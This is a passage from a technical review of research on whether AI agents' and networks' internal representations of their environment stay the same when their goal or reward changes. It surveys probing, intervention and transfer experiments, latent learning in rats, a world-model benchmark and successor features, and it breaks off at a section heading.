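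Halvagal and colleagues never moved the goal of the maze, so they did not test whether a representation depends on the goal's location. As in the two-by-two grid, moving the goal changes which states are equivalent and changes the best action in many of them. If, as their results suggest, DQN groups states by equivalence and PPO by best action, agents trained with a new goal should group the same states differently under either algorithm. The change would probably be largest in the later layers, in which case an early visual encoder could still be the same for both goals.

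### Changing only the reward

"Task" can refer to the target, the reward, the available actions or the physics of the environment. An experiment that changes only the reward would address this report's question most directly. Research on reusing parts of trained agents has come close to such an experiment.

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, trained PPO agents to drive a simulated racing car from images. In the standard task, the agent earns rewards for progress along the track and pays a small penalty at every step. In the "slow" task there is no penalty per step, but the agent loses 100 points if its speed exceeds 35. The images, the track and the behaviour of the car are the same. (The slow task also allows 3,000 steps instead of 1,000, so the reward isn't quite the only change.)

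Researchers tested whether two agents' representations are compatible by connecting one agent's encoder to the other agent's controller, which is everything after the encoder, and letting the combination drive. *R3L* did this with specially trained agents. A year later, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) did it with ordinary agents. It used pairs of matching images to fit an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift, from one encoder's activity to the other's, with no further training.

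The table gives average scores for encoders from the standard task on a track with green grass. The first row is the baseline because only the seeds differ.

| Controller's task | Agent trained whole | Parts joined without a map | Parts joined with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 829 | 175 | 822 |
| Slow | 996 | 148 | 764 |
| Commands in a different order | 879 | 106 | 846 |
| No "do nothing" command | 889 | 213 | 781 |

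Without a map, one agent's encoder doesn't work with another agent's controller, even if both agents were trained on the same task. When a map is added, combining agents trained from different seeds barely lowers the score. Combining agents trained with different rewards lowers it by about 230 points, although the combined agent still drives far better than one without a map. An encoder trained without a speed penalty evidently provides most of what a speed-limited controller needs, in a form that a simple map can translate.

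The change of reward may not have caused the whole loss. The standard deviation for the slow controller was 287, compared with 62 for the standard one, so some combinations probably worked well and others badly. The slow task also penalizes small errors heavily, since a moment of excess speed incurs a 100-point penalty. Joining slow-trained encoders to slow-trained controllers from other seeds would show how much of the loss occurs without a change of reward.

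The 2024 version comes closer to testing whether encoders rank images by similarity in the same order. Its controllers receive only the cosine similarities between the encoder's representation of the current image and its representations of a fixed set of reference images, so a controller can work with a new encoder only if that encoder represents roughly the same images as alike. Standard encoders from other seeds passed this test, scoring 781 compared with 832 for agents trained end to end. With the slow controller, the score dropped to 268 for encoders trained on green grass, 476 for red and 564 for blue.

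A change of reward may preserve content but alter ordering. These results are consistent with a change in ordering but are too noisy to establish one. Slow agents trained this way scored only 624 even when whole, so they were already poor drivers, and the standard deviations for red and blue were over 400.

The 2025 method also failed in Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. An agent assembled from parts of agents trained on the same task with different seeds scored 19, compared with 221 for a whole agent. When the controller came from an agent trained under weaker gravity, the score fell to −242. The change in gravity doesn't explain the whole drop from 221, because about 200 points of it appeared when only the seeds differed.

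A reward can also change without retraining. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers that learn a new environment from a record of past experience in their input. The researchers set every reward in that record to zero and measured how well the network's similarity matrix matched the true layout of the environment. In a tree-shaped maze, removing the rewards appeared to change the match considerably. The researchers caution that other measures may suit such mazes better, so the result suggests that reward affects how a network arranges places but does not yet establish how much.

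### Seven tasks about one map

In reinforcement learning, changing the reward usually changes where the agent goes and therefore what it sees. Park (2026) avoided this in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* by training small transformers that answer questions and take no actions. The environment was a flat map of 5,075 real cities. The transformers saw only arbitrary code numbers for the cities and the answers to questions about them, never the map itself. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and the compass direction from one to another.

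Park first trained a separate network on each task. One task, deciding whether two line segments cross, was too hard to learn alone. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from each of the other six networks, so all six contained that information. But the geometry of their representations was very different, with the cities arranged in threads for the distance task, in a smooth sheet for the angle task, and in separate clusters for the compass task.

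Park measured these differences with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, it compares how each network relates the inputs to one another, but it uses products of the centred activity instead of cosines. If $K$ and $L$ are the two networks' matrices of such products,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|},$$

where $\langle K, L \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|K\|$ is the square root of $\langle K, K \rangle$. The result is 1 if the representations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. For agents 1 and 2 in the three-square example it is 0.35. Networks trained on single tasks varied a good deal even between seeds, but the differences between tasks were still clear, and the distance task stood out most.

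The networks became much more alike when each learned several tasks. Park compared networks that had no task in common, for example one trained on distances and areas and another on angles and compass directions. Their CKA was far higher than for networks trained on one task each, and averaged about 0.85 in the later layers. Variation between seeds also fell. A likely explanation is that far fewer arrangements of the cities work for several tasks than for one.

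In the apartment experiments, each of Wijmans and colleagues' agents learned to find a set of objects, so every agent already had many goals. Their encoders may have been alike because each agent's goals were varied, not because the choice of goal makes no difference. Training each agent to find only one object would be a harder test of whether agents with different goals learn similar encoders.

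Park's networks differ greatly from agents in a simulated apartment. They share a six-layer architecture, they learn from correct answers rather than rewards, and all seven tasks are about the same two coordinates. Training on a pair of tasks that need different facts about the cities, such as their positions and their populations, might not make the networks' representations more similar.

Even if a network has one representation for all its tasks, training on one task may not update it for the others. Park trained a network on all seven tasks, then trained it further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one task at a time. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities in every task to a significant degree. After training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Combining distances with another task also tended to give worse results than the better of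 the two alone. When the further training included distances, a probe fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when distances were left out. A network trained on the Atlantic cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the errors.

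## Reading and changing internal states while the goal varies

Researchers can test whether a single agent's representation survives a change of goal by finding a way to read facts from its activity under one goal, then checking whether the same method works under another. Very few experiments on agents have done this. Most researchers who read or alter an agent's internal states keep its goal the same.

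### What a probe can establish

A linear probe estimates a variable, such as the position of a ball, as a weighted sum of the network's activity. If $h$ is the list of numbers the units produce in some state, the estimate is

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b.$$

The researcher freezes the network, records $h$ in many states, chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that fit the true values best, and tests the probe on new states. The usual score is

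$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A high probe score doesn't prove that the network learned anything. If the ball is visible in the input, a probe may be able to find it even in the activations of a network with random weights. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network and to the raw input for comparison. They also keep the probe weak, because a powerful one could compute the answer itself. For example, a probe as powerful as a chess engine could work out the best move from a list of the pieces on the board, even though the list doesn't encode that move.

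The network may also never use the information that a probe finds. To check, researchers shift the activity along the probe's direction,

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift. If the network relies on this encoding of the ball's position, it should now behave as if the ball were somewhere else. Any large disturbance can change behaviour, so researchers need to compare the result with shifts of the same size in random directions.

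### Applying one goal's probe under another

The most useful test for shared representations is to fit a probe for a fact under goal A and apply it with the same $w$ and $b$ under goal B. The researcher also fits a fresh probe under B. If the old probe works, the agent encodes the fact in a compatible form under both goals. If only the fresh probe works, the agent encodes the fact in a different form under B. If neither works, the fact may be missing under B, or the probe may be too weak to detect it.

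If a probe fitted under one goal still works under another, that is evidence that the agent's representations under the two goals share content, but not that they rank the same objects as most similar. In the four-object example, a colour probe fitted while the agent fetches keys still classifies every object correctly when the agent switches to fetching red things, even though a different object is now most similar to the red key.

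The result can depend on which goal the researcher starts with, since a probe fitted while the agent fetches red things fails when the agent fetches keys. Researchers should therefore fit a probe under each goal and test it under the other, and check whether a probe that fails needs only a new cut-off.

The choice of score matters too. Suppose the probe estimates colour as a number instead of sorting objects into two classes. Blue objects produce a colour signal of 0.1 when the agent fetches keys and 1 when it fetches red things. A probe fitted under the first goal multiplies the signal by 10, so under the second goal it estimates 10 for blue objects instead of 1. Its $R^2$ is then −161, although its estimates still correlate perfectly with the true colours.

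Even a perfect $R^2$ under both goals wouldn't establish a common ordering, because a colour probe doesn't measure shape. If the colour weight stays at 1 while the shape weight rises from 0.1 to 2, every colour reading stays the same, but the red key's nearest neighbour changes from the red apple to the blue key. To compare orderings, researchers have to measure the distances between objects under each goal.

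Interventions may also need rescaling when the goal changes. A shift of 0.1 along the colour direction makes a red key look blue to the key-fetching agent. Under the other goal, the same shift covers only a tenth of the distance from red to blue. A researcher who didn't rescale it might wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped using colour.

### Probing game simulators

Much of this research grew out of work on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that it had developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions, and Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes could read this representation. The network's only task was to predict moves, so these experiments didn't vary the goal.

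Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, asked whether networks trained to simulate a game from its screen images develop similar representations. The study used two simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS compresses each image into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict what comes next. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise step by step. The table gives the best $R^2$ of linear probes for the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle sideways to hit a ball.

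| What the probe reads | Ball, sideways | Ball, up and down | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of learning, since the probe could read both from the raw pixels. The ball results are more informative, but the baseline probes seem to have overfitted, because they scored far below 0 and a probe that always predicted the average would score about 0. Better-tuned probes might have decoded more from the pixels and narrowed the gap.

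Most of the information the probes found in IRIS came from its compression stage. Probes of that stage alone scored 0.83 for the ball's sideways position, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. The probes therefore show that IRIS represents the state of its environment, but not that it has a world model in the narrow sense. As Zhang notes, probes of single frames can miss what the transformer encodes about change over time.

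In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's sideways position scored −0.27, while a small neural network scored 0.91. A researcher who used only linear probes would have concluded that the layer no longer encoded that position.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activity along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses those directions, because larger shifts along almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the paper reports no random shifts for comparison. The measure also covers only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

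Zhang didn't vary the goal either. Testing a simulator across goals would also be less informative than testing an agent. If the simulator only predicts the next screen and never receives the goal, its representation of a given screen can't change with the goal, even if the representation in the part of the agent that chooses actions does.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so good players plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent that plays the game well without a built-in model of it has learned to plan.

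The agent's network keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. The researchers fitted probes to these numbers to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which direction. Each probe had only 160 weights and so had little capacity to compute a plan itself, but these probes predicted far better than the same probes fitted to the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the raw-board probes considerably but barely improved the probes fitted to the network. The network had evidently already brought the relevant information about the rest of the board to each square.

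To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the network's activity by adding the probe's "never" direction on the short route and the direction for a particular move at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route.

| Layer altered | Agent's own route, probe directions | Agent's own route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
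|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions also often sent the agent the long way round, but the probes' directions worked much better, especially in the third layer. This is stronger evidence than Zhang's because the agent took the route the researchers had chosen, rather than just behaving differently.

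*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used similar probes on harder levels, which an agent can't solve greedily.

In the experiments by Bush and colleagues, the targets move from level to level, but the goal is always to get the boxes onto them. A plan should change with the goal, so a cross-goal test would have to compare how the network represents individual moves. If the same agent also learned to clear boxes off the targets, the plan to push a box left would appear at different squares, but a probe fitted under the old goal could test whether the network still represented "push left" in the same way.

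### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to varying the goal. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B text descriptions of mazes 7 to 15 squares wide. The descriptions covered the whole maze, and the model chose one move at a time to reach a goal square. Its moves were less accurate in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change its accuracy.

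In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze with two equally short routes, one containing a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71% against 76%).

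Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always override this association. If so, the model's earlier training sometimes led it to treat keys as important even when its goal made them irrelevant.

#### The map inside the model

The researchers also tried to read a map of the maze from the model's activity. They trained a small neural network to identify what was in a given square, using the square's coordinates and the model's activity at the end of the prompt. In mazes 11 squares wide, the network was correct about 76% of the time. It often marked several squares around the true position as the goal or the agent, but its best guesses for each were on average less than two squares off, even in the largest mazes. It was less reliable at identifying walls.

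A linear probe scored only 39%, so Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. The probe's design may explain part of the difference. The linear probe took a square's coordinates as two extra numbers in a weighted sum, so within any one maze it could assign each kind of square only to a single unbroken region. It couldn't have identified scattered walls correctly, however the model encoded them. Fitting a separate linear probe for each square would avoid this problem.

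The decoded maps helped to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map, so the model may have planned well from an inaccurate map. Some of this agreement could be chance, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other mazes would show how much of the agreement is chance.

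The probes recovered about 75% of the map before the model wrote out its reasoning and 60% afterwards, while the accuracy of a separate probe for the next move rose from 42% to 66%. A researcher comparing two goals would therefore have to probe the model's activity at the same stage of reasoning under both. Otherwise, a change that occurs during reasoning could be mistaken for an effect of the goal.

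Preliminary interventions were much less successful. The researchers made a second version of a maze with the agent or the goal moved, and replaced some of the model's activity on one version with its activity on the other. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in all the layers, either at the words describing the maze or just before the model gave its move. A probe can therefore read the map at a particular place even if the model doesn't rely on the copy there.

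#### How far the goal varied

The goal square moved from maze to maze, and the probes could locate it in many positions. But the researchers fitted the probes to mazes with many different goal squares, and didn't test whether a probe fitted with the goal in one part of the maze would work with the goal in another. The instruction to reach the goal square also stayed the same in all the probing experiments.

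The mazes with keys varied whether the model needed the key, but the researchers measured only its behaviour there. They could fit a probe for the key's location in mazes with a door, then apply it unchanged in mazes without a door. If the probe worked equally well in both, the model would be encoding the key's location whether or not the key was useful. A second probe could test whether the model also represented the useless key as its next destination, which would help explain the detours.

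### When several tasks produce one layout

Small networks trained on several tasks give a better idea of when a representation should persist when the goal changes. This depends largely on whether the network performs all its tasks at once or one at a time.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions at once about the same input. Each input was determined by five hidden variables, scrambled so that a linear probe couldn't read them reliably outside the range it was fitted on. For each question, the network had to decide which side of a randomly placed flat boundary the five variables fell on. An animal faces the same kind of question when it judges from a berry's colour and shape whether it is edible.

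The researchers then fitted a probe on inputs from one half of the range and tested it on the other half. If the probe succeeded, the network had arranged the variables regularly enough that a rule learned for red berries would also work for blue ones. With a single task, the network's activity collapsed onto one line and the probe did badly. With eight tasks, probes that sorted inputs into two classes were over 90% accurate on the unseen half. With nine, probes for the variables' exact values reached an $R^2$ above 0.8.

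The tasks also had to be related. Johnston and Fusi tried questions made by dividing the range into a grid and randomly assigning "yes" or "no" to each cell. Networks trained only on these questions didn't develop the regular layout, because knowing the answer to one question barely helped predict the answer to another. But networks that learned 15 of the original questions kept a strongly regular layout even when they also learned 45 of the random ones.

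*When do neural networks learn world models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that networks with a bias towards a certain class of simple functions can recover the variables behind even complex tasks. The result depends on the network's architecture.

#### Why the network has to encode the whole state

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove that noise can force a network to encode exact values even if its tasks ask only for yes or no. Their ideal network makes $t$ noisy observations of a point and gives the probability that the point lies beyond each of several flat boundaries. If $\mu$ is the best estimate of the point and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, the probability for boundary $i$ is

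$$\hat{Y}_i = \Phi\left(\frac{c_i \cdot \mu - b_i}{\sigma / \sqrt{t}}\right).$$

Here $c_i \cdot \mu - b_i$ is the estimate's distance past the boundary, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance into a probability. The probability therefore determines the distance, and enough distances determine the point.

For example, suppose a point has two coordinates and $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is 0.1. One task is to decide whether the first coordinate is above 0, and the other is to decide the same for the second. If the network outputs 0.84 and 0.31, the distances must be 0.10 and −0.05, so its estimate of the point is (0.10, −0.05). Without noise, the network would output 1 and 0, which gives only the sign of each coordinate.

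The proof requires at least as many tasks as coordinates, with boundaries that together cover every direction. Experiments with recurrent networks agreed well with the proof. Probes fitted in three of the four quarters of a two-dimensional space had a median $R^2$ of 0.96 in the remaining quarter, almost the same as probes fitted in all four.

The proofs about agents with many goals left open how much of the model an agent's activity contains at any one moment. The networks studied by Vafidis and colleagues answer every question at once. Their activity at a single moment therefore has to contain the whole estimate. (The estimate describes the present state, however, and not what will happen next.)

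#### One task at a time

Neither of these experiments tests what happens when the goal changes, because the networks never receive a goal. A goal-conditioned agent is more like the networks in Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*. These networks received an image of a blurry spot and had to judge its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in another, with an extra input signalling the context.

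The networks learned one of two kinds of solution, depending on the size of their random initial weights. Networks with large initial weights represented both positions in both contexts. Those with small initial weights developed a separate layout for each task, greatly weakening the representation of the irrelevant position and encoding the two relevant ones along perpendicular directions. This second solution is much like the example of the four objects, in which the colour weight drops when the agent is fetching keys.

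The tasks were the same in both cases, so they alone didn't determine whether the network used a common layout. Networks with large starting weights learned up to ten times faster, but those with small ones were more robust to noisy inputs. Someone who wanted an agent with a task-independent representation might therefore prefer large starting weights, despite some loss of robustness.

Flesch and colleagues also ran what amounts to a cross-goal probe test on people. Participants in a brain scanner judged pictures of trees by branch density in one context and leaf density in the other. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to read a feature while it was relevant, then applied it to the same feature during the other task. The classifier worked in the early visual cortex but not reliably in three frontal and parietal regions that help control behaviour.

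That failure doesn't prove that the control regions lost the irrelevant feature, because brain scans are noisy and a weakened signal is hard to detect. In one of the three regions, the result met the ordinary significance threshold but not the stricter one the researchers used to account for testing several regions. The contrast between early and late stages also suggests examining later stages in artificial agents, since Wijmans and colleagues compared only their agents' visual encoders, an early stage.

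#### Similar tasks share more

Yang and colleagues reported in 2019 that recurrent networks that performed one task at a time reused what they had learned across related tasks. Vafidis and colleagues point out that this work didn't establish whether the networks' internal representations were laid out regularly enough for a probe trained on one task to work on another.

The amount of sharing seems to depend on what the tasks require. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks, with a cue indicating which one to perform. During the cue, four of the tasks used largely overlapping directions of activity. The fifth task used almost perpendicular directions. It presented its options in sequence, so the network had to remember them. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025)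 reports similar reuse in monkeys that switched between three related tasks.

Vafidis and colleagues argue that tasks produce a common layout only if they constrain the representation at the same time, which would explain why networks that switch between tasks usually lack one. An agent that receives one goal at a time is less likely to develop a common layout. It still may, as the networks with large starting weights did, but performing well on many goals does not guarantee it.

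### Does the probe supply the structure?

Critics of probing argue that the structure may come from the probe instead of the agent. The researcher chooses what to look for and trains the probe on correct answers. Richens and colleagues observe that this can make it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

A probe that works under a second goal may still be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the network. Suppose a network copies a picture of the maze into its activity, and a powerful probe computes the shortest route from that copy. If the researcher switches the agent's goal from keys to fruit, the maze stays the same, so the probe keeps working even though the network never represented the route. Comparisons with raw input and untrained networks are therefore as necessary under the second goal as under the first.

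Weak probes are less likely to work out a plan themselves instead of reading it from the agent, and other evidence can sometimes rule this out. Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban agent stand still for five steps before acting. The board didn't change, but the plans that the probes read from the agent's activity became steadily more accurate. A copy of the board would have given the probes no new information, so the improvement must have come from the agent's own computation.

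Arghal and colleagues used probes of different sizes to read the language model's next ten moves. After the model had finished reasoning, a two-layer probe did better than a four-layer one. This suggests that the probes weren't solving the maze themselves, since larger probes should have been better at that. The result is less decisive than the Sokoban one, because overfitting can also make a larger probe do worse.

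### Do interventions assume what they are meant to prove?

Richens and colleagues see a risk of circular reasoning in using interventions to prove that an agent has a world model, even though interventions seem to answer the worry about probes. Researchers alter the agent's representation of the world and check that it acts as though the world had changed in the same way. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to such changes must already have a causal model. Requiring consistent responses therefore amounts to assuming the kind of model that the experiment is supposed to find.

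The objection is sound if a researcher assumes that the agent will respond consistently. It is weaker if the researcher measures the response, because the agent might fail to respond consistently, so the experiment doesn't presuppose its result. When Bush and colleagues altered the planned route of a box in the first layer, their agent took the intended route in only 56% of levels, and the single-layer changes to the language model had no effect.

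When changing a representation doesn't change the agent's behavior as expected, the result is harder to interpret. The agent might never use that representation, it might have another copy elsewhere, or the change might have produced activity unlike any that occurred in training. The agent might also use the representation but lack the causal knowledge to respond sensibly. Researchers who treated every failure as proof that the representation was irrelevant would be assuming that the agent was a capable causal reasoner.

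An agent can use the same representations across goals without having a full causal model of its environment, such as knowing what causes doors to open. To test whether an agent encodes a door the same way under two goals, a researcher could find the direction in its internal activity that distinguishes "open" from "shut" under one goal, then shift the activity along that direction under the other. If the agent then walked up to a shut door as though it were open, and random shifts of the same size had no such effect, the encoding would have carried over.

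## Tests that give an agent a goal it was not trained for

Researchers can also test what an agent has learned without looking inside it. They train the agent with one goal or none, then change the goal and see what it can do before any further training. An agent that ignored everything its first goal didn't require should have to learn the missing facts from scratch. The Reacher models passed a test of this kind when they supported goals about speed that weren't used in training. Transfer experiments with frozen encoders or Atari games are less direct, because the agent trains further on the new task.

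### Rats that learned a maze without food

Psychologists used this design long before machine learning. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. The third group found nothing for ten days and then found food every day.

During those ten days, the unfed rats made many more wrong turns than the fed ones. Once they began getting food, their errors dropped almost immediately to the level of the rats fed from the start. Ormrod (2008) concludes that they must have been learning just as much as the fed rats, although their behaviour hadn't shown it. Tolman called this latent learning, and proposed that reward affects what an animal does more than what it learns. Hugh Blodgett had found a similar drop in errors in 1929, in a simpler six-unit maze.

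The rats that always found food improved only gradually, so the others probably didn't learn the whole maze from their first meal or two. But a hungry rat that finds no food may still have a goal, such as getting out of the maze.

The experiment also required fairly little knowledge, because the food was always at the end of the maze and a narrow, strip-like map of the route there would have been enough. Tolman distinguished such maps from broad ones, which stay useful when something changes, in his 1948 article *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Many later readers took the article as an early explanation of behaviour by internal representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts the article.

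### Exploring first and answering questions later

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) turned the same idea into WorldTest, a test for AI systems and people. The agent first explores an environment without reward, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. When it chooses to move on, it gets a task that depends on how the environment works.

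Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and strategy games such as Nim. Each world has three tests, for 129 problems in total. The table compares the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from early 2026, with what an agent could achieve by chance.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Claude Opus 4.6 | Random choices |
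|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Pick the hidden part of a final image from six options | 44.2% | 16.7% |
| Change detection | Report when one of the world's rules changed | 19.8% | Not measured |
| Planning | Bring part of the grid into a given arrangement | 55.8% | 39.9% within 1,000 steps |

Opus 4.6 averaged 39.9%. OpenAI's o3, the best of the five models in the original study, scored 27.5%, and people scored 90.2%. In 12 of the 43 worlds, no model scored above zero on any test. Stronger models have come out since.

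The scoring favored people, however. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and used the 80th-percentile score for each problem to represent an engaged person, while each model had a single attempt. This probably widens the gap between people and models, but seems unlikely to account for all of it.

AutumnBench also doesn't quite test whether one description of a world serves several goals. Agents know before they explore which of the three tests they will take, so they can look for the facts it requires. Each model worked on one problem at a time, and each person did problems of only one type. A stricter version would let an agent explore once, without telling it which tests would follow, and then give it all three.

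### Predicting orbits and applying the law behind them

A network can predict what happens in an environment without being able to use the underlying law for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

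The researchers then gave it a new task, which was to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They trained the network further on the true forces for 1% of the observations from our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

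In a larger version, they trained it on forces from 9,000 simulated systems and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions on new systems. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. A simple nearest-neighbour method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

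A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbit contains almost no information about that mass, which could explain the network's poor results. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. The masses are constant within an orbit, so the network only had to learn the effect of distance. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the results were just as bad.

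Vafa and colleagues describe this as the lack of a world model, by which they mean a mapping from the data to the underlying state. A network that predicts the next positions this well comes close to having a world model in the narrow sense, at least for familiar orbits. But it seems to lack a representation of the state (masses, positions and velocities) that it can use for a new purpose.

#### Kepler's description and Newton's

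In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the network's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, so the network began with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe recovered position from these codes with an $R^2$ of only 0.86.

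Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers continuous coordinates from simplified orbits and varied how many past positions the networks could use. They then probed the networks for the force on the planet and the shape of its orbit. The approximate $R^2$ values were as follows.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions as input, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse to the path so far and continued it, as Kepler would have. With only two, it represented the force almost exactly. Limiting the network's input changed which description was clearest, even though the environment and training goal stayed the same. The networks with more positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so Newton's force-based description wasn't better for the original goal.

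Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's description would perform better in unfamiliar situations. Their orbits also all had a sun of the same strength, so the force depended on position alone. Researchers would still have to give the two-position network a new task to find out whether it can use the force it represents.

#### New questions about an Othello board

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained to predict moves in Othello. They assigned a random yes or no to each board position, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked its answers on other sequences of moves. A network that represents the board should give the same answer when two sequences lead to the same board and often different answers when they don't. Each of these is scored from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1. The last column gives accuracy on a less arbitrary question, whether black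 or white has more tiles.

| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers | Which colour has more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

Learning Othello didn't help at all by the first two measures, but it helped a great deal by the last. The random answers are unrelated to the contents of the board, so what a network has learned about individual tiles is of little use for learning them. Running only one of these tests could be misleading.

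The trained transformer was also more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal next moves. Its original task was to predict legal moves, so this resembles how an agent that fetches keys can treat red and blue keys as the same. Two such boards may allow different moves later in the game, but a transformer can reread all the moves played so far at every turn, so it doesn't have to store the difference.

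### Agents built to learn before they have a goal

Some agents learn about their environment in advance so that they can act on a new goal at once. One method uses successor features. The agent describes each state by a list of features, $\phi(s)$, such as whether it has just picked up a key or an apple. For each action it learns how much of each feature to expect from then on under a policy $\pi$:

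$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

None of this requires a reward. A goal arrives later as a list of weights, $w$, one for each feature. If the reward is $\phi(s) \cdot w$, the value of an action is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

*ABI* (2026) describes this as splitting an action's value into future dynamics that don't depend on reward and weights that do.

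Suppose a robot at a junction expects to collect 3 keys and 1 apple if it goes left, and 1 key and 2 apples if it goes right.

| Goal | Weights | Value of left, (3, 1) | Value of right, (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect keys, avoid apples | (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Collect apples | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The robot can go left for the first goal and right for the second without further learning. If it has learned successor features for several policies, it can compare all the policies at every step and take the action with the highest value, as *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains.

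#### When the features don't cover the goal

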